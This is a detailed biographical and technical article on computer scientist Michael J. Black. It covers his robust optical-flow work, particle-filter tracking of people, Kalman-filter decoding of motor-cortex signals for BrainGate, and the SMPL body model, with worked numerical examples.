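# Michael J. Black: a career in computer vision, from optical flow to digital humans

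## Education, and the Yale thesis on measuring motion in video

Michael J. Black, born in 1962, is an American computer scientist who works on computer vision, which uses computers to recover facts about the world from images. His early research produced a way to measure motion in video that tolerates bad data, and film studios adopted it for visual effects. His later group in Germany built SMPL, a mathematical model of the human body that researchers and companies use to reconstruct and animate people. Cyber Valley, a research consortium in southern Germany, now lists him as a vice president at Epic Games and an emeritus director of his former institute.

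A few terms recur throughout his work. Optical flow is the apparent motion of each point of an image from one video frame to the next. A mesh is a surface made of small polygons, whose corners are called vertices. A body model is a function that turns a short list of numbers into a 3D human body. Some of those numbers, the shape parameters, describe the body's build, such as how tall or heavy it is. Others, the pose parameters, give the rotation of each joint.

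Most of the dates below come from the CV on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *Michael Black*, which predates the move to Epic.

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1985 | BSc, computer science, University of British Columbia |
| 1985–1986 | Engineer, GTE Government Systems |
| 1986–1989 | Computer scientist, Advanced Decision Systems |
| 1989 | MS, computer science, Stanford University |
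| 1989–1992 | Research assistant, Yale University; PhD 1992 |
| 1990–1992 | Visiting researcher, NASA Ames Research Center |
| 1992–1993 | Assistant professor, University of Toronto |
| 1993–2000 | Xerox PARC: research staff, area manager from 1996 |
| 2000–2010 | Brown University: associate professor, full professor from 2004 |
| 2011 onward | Founding director, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS); now emeritus |
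| 2013–2017 | Co-founder and board member, Body Labs |
| 2017–2021 | Distinguished Amazon Scholar |
| 2018 onward | Co-founder, Meshcapade; chief scientist from 2022 |
| 2026 | Vice president, Epic Games |

### The route to Yale

After British Columbia, Black went to work in Mountain View, California. At GTE Government Systems he built expert systems, which reason from hand-written rules, to combine data from several sources and locate faults. At Advanced Decision Systems he worked on route planning for robotic vehicles and did his first vision research, some of it on motion. He earned his Stanford master's degree while working these jobs, and his adviser was John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence.

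At Yale his advisers were P. Anandan, a specialist in visual motion, and Drew McDermott, an artificial intelligence researcher. From June 1990 he did much of the work back in California, at NASA Ames. In an older CV, Black mentions two applications of that work, an autonomous landing on Mars and helicopter flight close to the ground. Both would need a motion estimate that is ready at every frame and improves as more frames arrive. This is what "incremental" means in the title of his thesis, *Robust Incremental Optical Flow*, although the thesis's lasting contribution was its work on robustness.

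### One equation, two unknowns

Brightness constancy is the assumption that a point keeps its brightness as it moves between frames. Let I be brightness, and let a point at (x, y) move with horizontal speed u and vertical speed v for a short time d. Then

I(x, y, t) = I(x + u·d, y + v·d, t + d).

For small motions a first-order approximation makes this linear. Let a be the rate at which brightness changes horizontally across the image, b the rate at which it changes vertically, and c the rate at which it changes over time at a fixed pixel. The assumption becomes

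a·u + b·v + c = 0.

A computer can measure a, b and c from the two frames. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, u and v, and every pair of values along a straight line satisfies it. On a vertical edge, for instance, b is zero, so u = −c/a but v could be anything, because the frames would look the same if the edge were also sliding up or down along its own length.

One remedy is to pool the equations from a patch of pixels and find the single motion that fits them best. The patch must be large enough to settle the answer, yet a large patch is likely to contain two things moving differently. Berthold Horn and Brian Schunck had proposed another remedy in 1981. They kept one equation per pixel and added a smoothness term, which penalises differences in flow between neighbours. Their method chooses the flow field that minimises the sum, over all pixels, of

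(a·u + b·v + c)² + λ × (squared differences in u and v between neighbours),

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. On a blank wall, where a and b are close to zero, the smoothness term fills in the flow from the surroundings.

Squaring is the right choice when errors follow a bell curve, but at the outline of a moving object they don't, because pixels on either side move differently. *The Robust Estimation of Multiple Motions* (Black and Anandan, 1996), the journal account of this work, gives an example from real footage of a person walking behind a plant. The plant and the background stand still while the person moves about 0.79 of a pixel to the left per frame. Least squares, the fit with the smallest sum of squared errors, gave 0.19 of a pixel to the left for the whole image, which matches neither the person's motion nor the still plant and background. Squared smoothness causes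 a similar error by turning the sudden jump in speed at an outline into a gradual ramp. Shadows, reflections and transparent surfaces also break brightness constancy, even away from outlines.

### Robust estimation

*Robust Incremental Optical Flow* (Black, 1992) treated all of these failures as outliers, measurements that break the assumptions of the model being fitted. Robust estimation fits a model so that outliers have little influence on the result. Statisticians already had the theory, and the vision researchers Shulman and Hervé had applied it to the smoothness term. Black and Anandan applied it to the brightness term as well, and chose penalties under which the influence of a gross error falls towards zero.

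The penalty in their best-known version is the Lorentzian. If r is the error at a pixel and σ a scale that the user sets, the penalty is

log(1 + r²/2σ²).

The influence of an error r on the answer is the slope of the penalty at r. For squared error the slope is 2r, which grows without limit. For the Lorentzian it is 2r/(2σ² + r²), which peaks at r = √2·σ and then declines. With σ = 1, an error of 8 has an influence of 0.24, about a third of the peak, compared with 16 under squared error.

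Five neighbouring pixels on one surface might give speeds of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9, the last spoiled by a passing shadow. Least squares returns the mean, 2.6, which is wrong for the surface and matches none of the measurements. The Lorentzian with σ = 1 can instead be minimised by repeatedly taking a weighted mean, in which each pixel has weight 2/(2 + r²), where r is the difference between its speed and the current estimate. Starting from 2.6, the four good pixels each have weight 0.44 and the bad one 0.05, so the new estimate is 1.21. In the next round the weights are 0.98 and 0.03, and the estimate is 1.06, where it settles.

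With such a penalty, the total can have several low points, and a search may stop in the wrong one. With σ = 0.5 and a starting guess of 9, the same procedure settles near 8.7, because the four good pixels are so far from the guess that they count as the outliers. Black and Anandan guarded against this with graduated non-convexity, a technique from Andrew Blake and Andrew Zisserman. The search starts with σ so large that no error counts as an outlier and the total has a single minimum. It then lowers σ in steps, starting each time from the previous answer. In the five-pixel example, the largest possible error is 8, so σ starts at about 5.7. The estimate is 2.0 at that stage, 1.06 at σ = 1, and 1.02 at σ = 0.5.

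This usually works, but Black and Anandan warn that it may miss the best solution, because the first, outlier-free fit "may be arbitrarily bad". Choosing the final σ also takes judgement, based on the expected camera noise and the expected size of the jumps in motion. Too large a σ blurs outlines, while too small a σ makes the method discard good measurements. No choice of σ helps when the unwanted motion in a patch is nearly as common as the wanted one. In a test with two moving noise patterns, a related robust penalty recovered the main motion until the other pattern filled about 40% of the window.

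### The link to line processes

Vision researchers already had a tool for motion boundaries, the line process, which places a switch between two neighbouring pixels. Turning the switch on replaces the smoothness penalty, r² for a difference r between the neighbours, with a fixed penalty α. With the switch at its best setting, the penalty is the smaller of r² and α. This is itself a robust penalty, r² capped at α, so the switch can be eliminated from the problem.

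Black and Anandan, in *A Framework for the Robust Estimation of Optical Flow* (1993), extended the switch to the brightness term and allowed it to take values between on and off. Black and Anand Rangarajan then worked out the general case in a 1996 paper on line processes and robust statistics, showing which penalties have an equivalent form with switches and how to convert in either direction. Engineers now know the result as Black–Rangarajan duality. For the Lorentzian, take a weight w between 0 and 1 and minimise

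w·r²/2σ² + (w − 1 − log w).

The best weight is 2σ²/(2σ² + r²), which is the weight in the five-pixel example when σ = 1. Substituting it into the expression gives log(1 + r²/2σ²). Introducing the weights turns a hard robust problem into a series of easy weighted least-squares problems. The switches can also encode extra knowledge, such as that an object's outline tends to continue from one pixel to the next.

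### How Black and Anandan tested it

The first prize-winning version, *Robust Dynamic Motion Estimation Over Time* (Black and Anandan, 1991), used a different robust penalty, −1/(1 + (r/σ)²), and added a third term that favoured steady acceleration over time. To find the minimum, the program considered nine slightly different velocities for each pixel at each frame and picked one at random, with better fits more likely. The choice was highly random for a patch of surface that had just come into view, and became less so the longer the program followed the patch. In a later note on the thesis, Black likened this search to the particle filter, the technique he would use for tracking people.

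The 1991 tests were modest. In the first, a 64 × 64 pixel noise pattern moved half a pixel right and down per frame, and the spread of the estimates shrank over 25 frames. In another, the method found sharp motion boundaries in eight frames of a Pepsi can. The hardest test used 100 frames from a low-flying helicopter, with camera jitter and motions of up to about four pixels. Except for the noise pattern, the results were shown only as pictures, and Black and his co-author had no proof that the search converges. The IEEE Computer Society gave the paper an Outstanding Paper Award.

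By 1993 they had replaced chance with the Lorentzian and the stepwise lowering of σ. They compared the method with least squares on a synthetic scene with 10% noise, another Pepsi can sequence and a scene of trees. The robust flow kept outlines that least squares smeared, but again the evidence was visual, and they had tuned λ by hand for each method. The error figures came in the 1996 journal paper. On the noisy synthetic scene it compares three combinations:

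| Brightness term | Smoothness term | Error in flow (pixels) | Error in brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Squared | 0.181 | 2.600 |
| Squared | Robust | 0.221 | 1.889 |
| Robust | Robust | 0.099 | 2.653 |

The middle row supports the thesis most strongly. It represents the usual practice of the time, which allowed for motion boundaries but treated the brightness data as reliable, and it did worse than plain least squares. Bad pixels pulled the estimated flow away from the true motion, and the robust smoothness term made this possible by placing boundaries where none existed. The fully robust version fitted the brightness data worst of the three but recovered the motion best, because much of what it did not fit was noise.

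The paper also tests its method on a computer-generated flight through Yosemite, where the true motion is known. The average error in the direction of the flow vectors was 4.46 degrees, against 10.44 for the best earlier method in its comparison that gave an answer at every pixel. This comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the older figures are for a version of the film with clouds. Leaving out the sky improves them by about a quarter, which would still leave the best of them near 7.8 degrees. Three other methods had lower errors, from 3.42 to 4.29 degrees, but they gave answers for fewer than half the pixels. The new method took nearly eight minutes to process a single pair of Yosemite frames on a workstation of the day.

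In 2013, the 1993 paper won the Helmholtz Prize, which is given to papers for their lasting influence about ten years or more after publication.

### In the cinema

*What Dreams May Come* (1998), which won the Oscar for visual effects, has a long sequence in which Robin Williams walks through a landscape made of brushstrokes. The crew filmed in Glacier National Park and used optical flow to make each painted stroke follow the leaf or blade of grass beneath it. The wind ruled out ordinary tracking, which follows a few marked points. According to fxguide's *Art of Optical Flow*, the team began with software from Kodak. Kim Libreri, who worked on the effects, recalled that they "ultimately found that the Michael Black published oflow algorithms were better". When the flow was still wrong, the artists could replace stray strokes with new ones.

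Black's method came into the *Matrix* films with the sequels, where fxguide names it as the basis of the system for capturing actors' faces. For the bullet-time shots in the first film, Bill Collis at the British firm Snell & Wilcox interpolated between cameras with his own software. *Universal Capture*, by Borshukov, Piponi and colleagues, describes the face-capture system but doesn't credit a particular flow algorithm. Five synchronised cameras filmed the actor. Software computed the flow in each view, used it to move the vertices of a neutral face model, and combined the views to get the motion in 3D. Small errors accumulated from frame to frame, and once they became visible, artists corrected the face by hand.

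Another programmer, who built a slow-motion tool on the Black and Anandan algorithm, told fxguide that some of the optimisations in the original paper "do not really work on real footage". The film industry's use of the method is good evidence that it was useful, though it needed a lot of fixing, and nobody in these accounts reports a measured comparison.

### Benchmarks, and what replaced the method

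In 2006 Black told fxguide that flow methods had become accurate except at motion boundaries, which had been the starting point of his thesis. Progress there was hard to judge because researchers had few scenes with known motion. The Middlebury benchmark, which Black helped to create in 2007, supplied more such scenes. Its makers covered real objects with fluorescent paint that is invisible in ordinary light, then photographed them under ultraviolet light to recover the true motion. They kept the true motion for the test scenes private and ranked submitted methods on a public website.

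A common benchmark made it possible to test which parts of a flow method matter, and Deqing Sun, Stefan Roth and Black did so in "Secrets of optical flow estimation and their principles" (2010). They found that the classical formulation, close to Horn and Schunck's, did surprisingly well with modern optimisation. Much of the recent gain came from replacing each flow value with the median of its neighbourhood between steps of the search. This step led to solutions that scored worse on the quantity the method was supposed to minimise, so the formula did not capture what made the results good. They then added a term to the formula to represent the effect of the median. It favours agreement among nearby pixels that probably belong to the same surface. The resulting program, Classic+NL, ranked first on the Middlebury benchmark in June 2010, according to Brown University's *Software available on-line*.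 The paper received the Longuet-Higgins Prize in 2020. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Michael J. Black awarded major “test of time” prize* (2020) reports that this made Black the only researcher to hold all three major test-of-time prizes in computer vision.

The Middlebury benchmark had few scenes, and the motions in them were small. In 2012 Daniel Butler, Jonas Wulff, Garrett Stanley and Black released a much larger dataset made from *Sintel*, an animated short film whose production files are open to anyone. Because every frame was computer-generated, they could calculate the true flow exactly and render the same scene with or without motion blur and fog. Methods near the top of the Middlebury ranking had difficulty with the new dataset. To check whether the film was a reasonable substitute for real video, they compared the statistics of its images and motions with those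 of real footage and found them similar. The paper won the Koenderink Prize, another test-of-time award, in 2022.

Sintel arrived just before neural networks took over the field. FlowNet, in 2015, was the first network to learn optical flow directly from pairs of frames. Its makers found Sintel too small to train on from scratch, so they trained first on a cruder synthetic set of flying chairs, then used Sintel to refine and test the network. RAFT, which Zachary Teed and Jia Deng published in 2020, compares all pairs of pixels between two frames and then repeatedly updates its estimate of the flow. It cut the average error on the harder version of Sintel to 2.86 pixels, from 4.10 for the best earlier published result. Hand-designed methods such as Classic+NL are no longer competitive.

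The strongest methods of 2025 descend from RAFT. One of them, WAFT, by Yihan Wang and Deng, led the ranking on Spring, a newer benchmark also made from an open animated film. These rankings change within months, so another method may well lead by the end of 2026. WAFT drops RAFT's table of comparisons and instead shifts the second frame's features by the current flow estimate, a technique related to the image warping that Black and Anandan used for large motions. Outliers are now handled during training. SEA-RAFT, a 2024 successor to RAFT, is trained with a penalty that has a separate component for ambiguous pixels, such as those that disappear behind another object, so that they do not dominate what the network learns.

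## Tracking people and decoding brain signals at Xerox PARC and Brown University

### Toronto: two motions in one window

When a patch of video contains two motions, robust estimation recovers one and discounts the other. In August 1992 Black began a year at the University of Toronto, where he and Allan Jepson tried modelling such a patch as a mixture of motions. A mixture model assumes that each measurement comes from one of several sources, but which one is not known in advance.

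Jepson and Black fitted the mixture with expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The program first uses its current estimates of the motions to compute the probability that each pixel belongs to each motion. It then re-estimates each motion by least squares, using those probabilities as weights.

Five pixels might have speeds of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5. If the initial guesses for the two motions are 2 and 4, the motions are assumed to be equally common, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then each pixel is 98% likely to belong to the motion with the nearer guess. The new estimates are 1.05 and 4.89, and one more round brings them to 1.00 and 5.00. The method suits reflections and transparent surfaces, where two motions occupy the same pixels, but someone has to decide how many motions to look for.

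### Xerox PARC: what a motion means

Black joined Xerox PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, in September 1993. He took over the Image Understanding area from Daniel Huttenlocher in 1996 and later founded the Digital Video Analysis group. In his CV at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Black describes his aim in this period as "motion explanation", which meant going from raw flow to a concept such as a gesture, a facial expression, or the flicker of fire. The intended uses included video indexing, teleconferencing and gesture-controlled computers.

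His work on faces with Yaser Yacoob, of the University of Maryland, shows how this worked. Within a small region such as an eyebrow, they described the flow at a point (x, y) with six numbers:

u = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y

v = a₃ + a₄x + a₅y

Here a₀ and a₃ give the shift of the region, a₁ + a₅ gives its expansion, and a₄ − a₂ gives its rotation. For the mouth they added a term in x² to the vertical motion, because the lips bend in a smile. They estimated the motion of the whole face separately, as if it were a flat surface, so that a nod would not look like a change of expression. Rules then classified the expression as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise from how these numbers rose and fell over time. Raised brows and an opening mouth, for example, indicated surprise.

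Black and Yacoob tested the system on 40 people in the laboratory and on clips from television and films. The University of Maryland named it an Invention of the Year for 1995. Its main attraction was that it could replace thousands of flow vectors with a few numbers that had an obvious physical meaning. Black later did something similar for the whole body.

### Thousands of guesses about one body

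In 2000, Hedvig Sidenbladh, Black and David Fleet tried to recover a person's 3D movement from a single camera. Their paper, *Stochastic Tracking of 3D Human Figures Using 2D Image Motion*, models the body as nine cylinders and three spheres. Twenty-five pose parameters set the angles of the shoulders, elbows, hips and knees, and the position and orientation of the torso. The program had to find all 25 in each frame of greyscale video, without a known background or special clothing.

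Several poses can produce the same image. A forearm tilted towards the camera may look like one tilted away, and one leg often hides the other. When a straight arm twists, only the movement of the sleeve's texture shows it. A tracker that keeps only its best guess has no alternative to fall back on if later frames contradict that guess. Averaging the candidates doesn't help, since a pose halfway between two good ones may fit the image badly.

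A particle filter instead keeps thousands of complete guesses, called samples, each with a score. For every new frame it does three things:

1. It draws a fresh set of samples from the old set, in proportion to their scores. A guess with 60% of the total score supplies about 6,000 of the next 10,000, while poor guesses tend to die out.
2. It moves each sample forward using a model of how people move, with some random variation.
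3. It scores each sample against the new image.

The scoring relies on brightness constancy. The program takes the pixels that a limb covered in the previous frame, wraps them onto the cylinder, moves the cylinder to the guessed pose and predicts how the limb should now look. Most differences between the predicted and actual brightness should follow a bell curve, but the model also gives each pixel a small chance of taking any of the 256 grey levels, so that a shadow or a wrinkle in a shirt does not rule out a good pose. This expresses the robust statistics of Black's thesis as probabilities. A hidden limb receives a fixed score, and the program multiplies the scores of all the limbs.

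Ten thousand samples are very few for 25 unknowns, which would have 33 million combinations even if each could take only two values. Sidenbladh and colleagues therefore restricted the samples to plausible walks. They recorded 13 walking cycles from four professional dancers as 3D motion-capture data and extracted the main ways in which the cycles differed. Five numbers captured about 95% of the variation. Adding the stage of the step and the torso's position and orientation brought the total to 12 unknowns.

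They reported three tests, each 50 frames long:

| Test | Samples | Unknowns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm moving | 2,000 | 8 | Twist of the upper arm uncertain until the arm bent, around frame 20 |
| Walking in a straight line | 5,000 | 9 | Person followed, but arms often wrong |
| Walking in a circle | 15,000 | 12 | Model drifting off the person by frame 50 |

The arm test demonstrates the idea best. While the arm was straight, the samples stayed spread over many possible twists. They gathered near the true value once the arm bent and provided the missing information. A tracker that kept only one guess would have had to choose a twist before then.

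The model drifted in the circle test because the tracker compared each frame only with the one before. Small errors in the torso's rotation accumulated, and the method had no way to correct them. Using a fixed picture of the person would have prevented this, but it would have failed as the viewpoint and lighting changed. The tracker was also slow, taking about five minutes per frame for 10,000 samples, and someone had to place the model by hand in the first frame. Sidenbladh and colleagues wrote that the tracker "will eventually lose track". They judged the results by drawing the model over the video, since they had no measurements of the true pose.

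In his Max Planck CV, Black credits his work with introducing particle filtering for 3D human tracking, but the 2000 paper cites Jonathan Deutscher and colleagues, who had tracked an arm in 3D with a particle filter the year before. Sidenbladh, Black and Fleet extended the approach to a whole walking body and used image motion where Deutscher's group had used edges. They received the 2010 Koenderink Prize for the paper.

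At Brown, Black and his student Leonid Sigal worked on removing the need to start tracking by hand. They treated the limbs as separate parts with flexible connections. Detectors found possible locations for each limb, and a procedure called belief propagation repeatedly updated each limb's probabilities using those of its neighbours. A program could then assemble a body from the image without knowing the previous pose. Neural networks have since replaced this method and routinely locate people and their joints in a single image.

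### Reading movement from the motor cortex

Black moved to Brown University in July 2000 and began working with the neuroscientist John Donoghue. They wanted to help people with paralysis control a computer or a robotic limb with signals from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs voluntary movement. Cells there fire at rates that vary with hand movement. Decoding these rates is similar to tracking a body, because in both cases a program must infer a hidden movement from noisy measurements that arrive over time.

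The group first tried a particle filter. It did better than a simple linear method with data from several hundred cells, but it was too slow for real-time control. Wu, Black and colleagues then turned to the Kalman filter, which needed less computation and which engineers had long used to follow targets and steer vehicles (*Neural Decoding of Cursor Motion using a Kalman Filter*, 2003). A Kalman filter keeps one estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. One estimate is enough if all the relationships are linear and all the errors follow bell curves, because the probabilities then have a single peak. Wu and colleagues called the bell-curve assumption crude for firing rates, but it made the calculation fast.

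The filter rests on two equations. Let x be the state of the hand at time step k: its position, velocity and acceleration, each in two directions, so six numbers in all. Let z be the list of firing rates. Then

xₖ₊₁ = A·xₖ + wₖ (state equation)

zₖ = H·xₖ + qₖ (observation equation)

The matrix A describes how the hand's state at one step leads to its state at the next, and H describes how each cell's firing depends on the hand's state. The terms w and q are random errors. Wu and colleagues estimated A and H by least squares from recordings of both hand movement and firing rates, then used the leftover errors to estimate the size of w and q.

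At each step the filter predicts the new state from the old one and corrects the prediction with the new firing rates. Suppose it predicts a speed of 10 with a variance of 4, while the cells alone indicate a speed of 16 with a variance of 8. The gain, which is the share of the disagreement that the filter accepts, is

4 / (4 + 8) = 1/3.

The new estimate is 10 + 1/3 × (16 − 10) = 12, and its variance is (1 − 1/3) × 4 = 2.67. The estimate is now more certain than either the prediction or the reading was alone. If the cells were noisier, with a variance of 36, the gain would fall to 0.1 and the estimate would be 10.6. The full filter does the same with matrices. If P is the uncertainty of the prediction and Q that of the firing rates, the gain is

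K = P·Hᵀ·(H·P·Hᵀ + Q)⁻¹.

The data came from one macaque with an array of 100 electrodes in the arm area of its motor cortex. The monkey gripped a jointed handle and moved a cursor to targets that appeared at random places on a screen. Wu and colleagues recorded 42 cells and counted their spikes in intervals of 70 milliseconds. About three and a half minutes of data were enough to fit the model, which they tested on roughly one more minute. They compared the model with a linear filter, which computed each hand position directly from the previous 1.4 seconds of firing.

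| Decoder | Mean squared error (cm²) |
|---|---|
| Linear filter | 8.30 |
| Kalman filter, no time lag | 7.09 |
| Kalman filter, 140 ms lag, without acceleration | 6.60 |
| Kalman filter, 140 ms lag | 6.28 |

The lag accounts for the delay between a cell's firing and the arm's movement. The typical error fell from about 2.9 cm to 2.5 cm, in a workspace 20 cm across. Wu and colleagues chose the lag that scored best in this same comparison, so the result in the last row is slightly too favorable, but the Kalman filter was more accurate than the linear one even without a lag.

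One monkey and one minute of test data are limited evidence. The movement was also reconstructed from recordings made while the monkey moved the cursor with its hand, so the test could not show how well an animal or a person would steer with the decoded signal. Someone steering that way can see the cursor's errors and correct them, and may also change how they try to move.

### BrainGate and people with paralysis

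BrainGate, which grew out of Donoghue's research, provided that test. Donoghue and the neurologist Leigh Hochberg were central to its clinical studies, and John Simeral and Sung-Phil Kim worked with Black on the decoding. In an early pilot study, a man with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) had moved a cursor continuously in two dimensions, but too inaccurately for many ordinary computer tasks.

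In *Neural control of computer cursor velocity by decoding motor cortical spiking activity* (2008), Kim, Simeral and colleagues compared decoder designs with two participants who had tetraplegia. Decoding the cursor's intended velocity gave more accurate control than decoding its position, and the participants achieved control sooner. Using a Kalman filter instead of a conventional linear filter improved control further. Velocity probably worked better partly because an error in decoded position makes the cursor jump, whereas a brief error in velocity moves it only slightly off course, and the user can steer back.

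The team later added a classifier that recognised when a user intended to click. About 1,000 days after surgery, a participant with tetraplegia from a brainstem stroke used the combined system on five consecutive days and selected the correct target about 91% of the time. In his Max Planck CV, Black claims the first uses of particle and Kalman filters to decode signals from the motor cortex, and the first point-and-click interface of this kind for people with paralysis. Others had already used related filters to decode signals from other parts of the brain. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that estimated a rat's location from cells in its hippocampus.

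*Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (2026) still used this method, decoding cursor velocity with a Kalman filter. Unlike the monkeys in the earlier experiments, paralysed people cannot supply hand movements for training, so the participants imagined following a cursor that moved by itself. The researchers used this data to build a first version of the decoder. The participants then steered with that version while the computer reduced any movement away from the direct line to the target, and the researchers refined the decoder on the new data.

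At least one person now uses a brain-controlled cursor in daily life. The participant in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) reached 2.9 bits per second, roughly one correct choice among seven or eight options every second. He used the cursor for an average of about two hours a day to write, browse the web and make video calls, even though his electrodes were in an area of the cortex that controls speech.

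### The shape of a particular person

Cylinders are accurate enough to track a person walking, but they don't capture an individual's body shape. While Black was at Brown, police in Virginia asked him to help identify the suspect in a robbery and murder at a 7-Eleven from surveillance video. His group used a statistical model of the body to check parts of the evidence, including the suspect's height. Height can only rule a suspect out, because many people are the same height. The Henrico County police gave Black a commendation in April 2007 for work that his Brown University biography describes as forensic video analysis.

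Progress also depended on measuring errors, which was not possible in the 2000 tracking paper. In 2006 Sigal and Black released HumanEva, a dataset that pairs video with motion capture of the same movements. In its main part, seven cameras filmed four people performing six kinds of action, such as walking and boxing, while a separate system located reflective markers on their bodies. Researchers could now score a tracker by the average distance between true and estimated joint positions. The dataset was small and recorded in a laboratory, and the markers were visible in the video, so a good score did not guarantee good results in other settings.

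For shape, Black's group adopted SCAPE, a body model that Dragomir Anguelov and colleagues had published in 2005. It starts from a template mesh of triangles and changes each triangle's edges in three ways. If e is an edge of the template, the new edge is

R·S·Q·e,

where Q adds the bulging and stretching that come with a pose, S changes the build of the body, and R rotates the body part. The triangles no longer meet exactly after this, so a least-squares step finds the vertices that fit them best. Anguelov's group learned the variations from 3D scans, which means that a short list of shape parameters can describe a realistic person.

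In 2007 Alexandru Balan, Sigal, Black and colleagues fitted SCAPE to pictures from several synchronised cameras. The program generated a shape and pose, compared the model's outline with the person's outline in each view, and searched at random for a better match, much as the particle filter had done for cylinders. Clothing such as a coat hides the body's true outline, so the following year Balan and Black treated the clothed outline as an outer limit that the body must fit inside. They combined several poses of the same person, since clothes hang loosely in different places as someone moves, and used a shape model learned from more than 2,000 scans.

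By 2009 the group could fit the model to a single photograph or even a painting if a user clicked on a few points of the body and entered the person's height. The height was needed because a tall person far from the camera can look the same as a short person close to it. The program used the clicks to find a starting pose, separated the person from the background, and adjusted the model to match the outline and shading. SCAPE was awkward to use outside research because its triangle-by-triangle construction did not work with standard animation software. Black's group later replaced it with SMPL.

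## Modelling the human body at the Max Planck Institute

In 2011 Black moved to Germany as a founding director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which the Max Planck Society had just set up in Tübingen and Stuttgart. A Max Planck director gets a long-term budget for a department, chooses what it works on, and does not have to teach. Professors usually depend on grants that last a few years, which makes it hard to keep a body scanner and the engineers who run it.

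Black's department, Perceiving Systems, set out to recover the whole surface of the body from images. Researchers had often described a pose by the positions of 10 to 12 joints. *Expressive Body Models*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this too poor a description of human behaviour, because people show emotion through the surface of the face and touch the world with the surface of the body. To measure that surface, the department used a full-body scanner made by 3dMD, and later one that could scan people as they moved.

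Animation software could not handle SCAPE, so animators used blend skinning, in which each vertex of a mesh follows the nearby bones. Blend skinning is fast and every game engine supports it, but it distorts the body at the joints, so artists had to sculpt corrections by hand. *SMPL* (Loper, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) kept the standard skinning and learned the corrections from scans.

### How SMPL builds a body

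SMPL starts with an average body, a mesh of 6,890 vertices. Each vertex has three coordinates, so the list that describes this body, T̄, has 20,670 numbers. Two much shorter lists, β and θ, control the body's shape and pose. β usually has 10 shape parameters. θ has 72 pose parameters, three for the rotation at each of 23 joints and three for the orientation of the whole body.

Each shape parameter multiplies a fixed list of 20,670 offsets, S, which moves every vertex a little:

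T_shape = T̄ + β₁·S₁ + β₂·S₂ + … + β₁₀·S₁₀.

Loper and colleagues found the offsets by principal component analysis, a statistical method that identifies the few directions in which a set of measurements varies most. They first had to put all the scans into the same pose so that a slouch would not count as part of a person's build.

A tall person's knees are higher than a short person's, so the joints have to move with the shape. SMPL computes each joint as a weighted average of points on the surface:

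J = M·T_shape,

where M is a matrix of learned weights. None of the weights is negative, and training pushes them to add up to one, which discourages joints outside the body.

Skinning then poses the body. Each vertex t has a weight w for each body part that influences it, with at most four parts per vertex, and moves to

t′ = w₁·G₁·t + w₂·G₂·t + …

Here G₁·t is where the vertex would end up if it belonged entirely to part 1. G₁ depends on the pose and the joint positions J.

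Skinning can make a bent elbow shrink. Suppose a point at (1, 0), one unit from the joint, belongs half to the upper arm and half to the forearm. If the forearm turns 90 degrees while the upper arm stays still, the upper arm would leave the point at (1, 0) and the forearm would carry it to (0, 1). Skinning averages these positions to get (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 units from the joint. If the point moves outward by 0.41 before skinning, to (1.41, 0), the average becomes (0.71, 0.71), which is one unit from the joint again.

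SMPL learns such offsets for every vertex. A 3 × 3 matrix describes the rotation at each joint, so 23 joints give 207 numbers. Let rₙ be one of these numbers and rₙ* its value in the rest pose. The complete body before skinning is

T = T_shape + (r₁ − r₁*)·P₁ + … + (r₂₀₇ − r₂₀₇*)·P₂₀₇,

where each P is another list of 20,670 offsets. In the rest pose every bracket is zero, so the correction vanishes.

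Loper and colleagues use the example of a neck to explain why the offsets should not be proportional to the joint angles. Skinning makes the neck shrink whether the head turns left or right. If the offset were proportional to the angle, +0.41 at 90 degrees would become −0.41 at −90 degrees, and a point that should be one unit from the axis would end up only 0.42 units away. The entries of a rotation matrix include the cosine of the angle, which is the same in both directions, so an offset of 0.41 × (1 − cosine) gives the right answer at both 90 and −90 degrees. At 45 degrees it puts the point 1.04 units away, compared with 0.92 without any correction. Rotation matrices also keep the corrections bounded, because their entries always lie between −1 and 1.

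### Training and testing

Loper and colleagues trained separate models for men and women. They modelled body shape using 1,700 scans of men and 2,100 of women from CAESAR, a survey made for ergonomics. They based the pose corrections on 1,786 of their own scans of 20 men and 20 women in many poses. A program aligned the same mesh to every scan, so that a given vertex always marked the same place on the body. Training then adjusted each model to bring its vertices as close as possible to the aligned ones.

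The pose corrections alone contain 207 × 20,670 numbers, or about 4.3 million, and they had to be learned from only 20 people of each sex. To keep the model from fitting these people too closely, the training penalised large corrections.

The four other authors had already worked with Black on parts of the problem. Matthew Loper developed the software that calculated how to adjust the model during training. Javier Romero had worked on aligning meshes to scans. Gerard Pons-Moll led the work on Dyna, a model of how soft tissue wobbles. The SMPL paper adapts Dyna in an extension trained on about 40,000 meshes of moving people. Naureen Mahmood contributed to Dyna and to MoSh, a method for recovering bodies from motion capture, and later co-founded Meshcapade.

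In their main test, Loper and colleagues compared SMPL with BlendSCAPE, their group's version of SCAPE, trained on the same data. They fitted both models to 120 new meshes of four women and two men, in two ways. In the first, they adjusted shape and pose together. In the second, they kept each person's shape fixed and adjusted only the pose, to check whether the models separated the two properly. SMPL was on average about half a millimetre more accurate. Skinning without the learned corrections was much less accurate.

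A difference of half a millimetre across six people is weak evidence that one model is more accurate. But even if SMPL was only as accurate as BlendSCAPE, the older model, it was the better choice because it ran in Maya, Blender, Unity and Unreal Engine. It also needed about a sixth as many basic multiplications, because it uses three numbers per vertex, while BlendSCAPE uses nine per triangle and has roughly two triangles per vertex.

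Black had expected simplicity to reduce accuracy. In Datagen's interview *Body Models*, he compares this with an earlier case in which a Kalman filter beat his elaborate particle filter, and advises others to "start with the simple solution" and develop something fancier when it breaks.

### Bodies from markers and photographs

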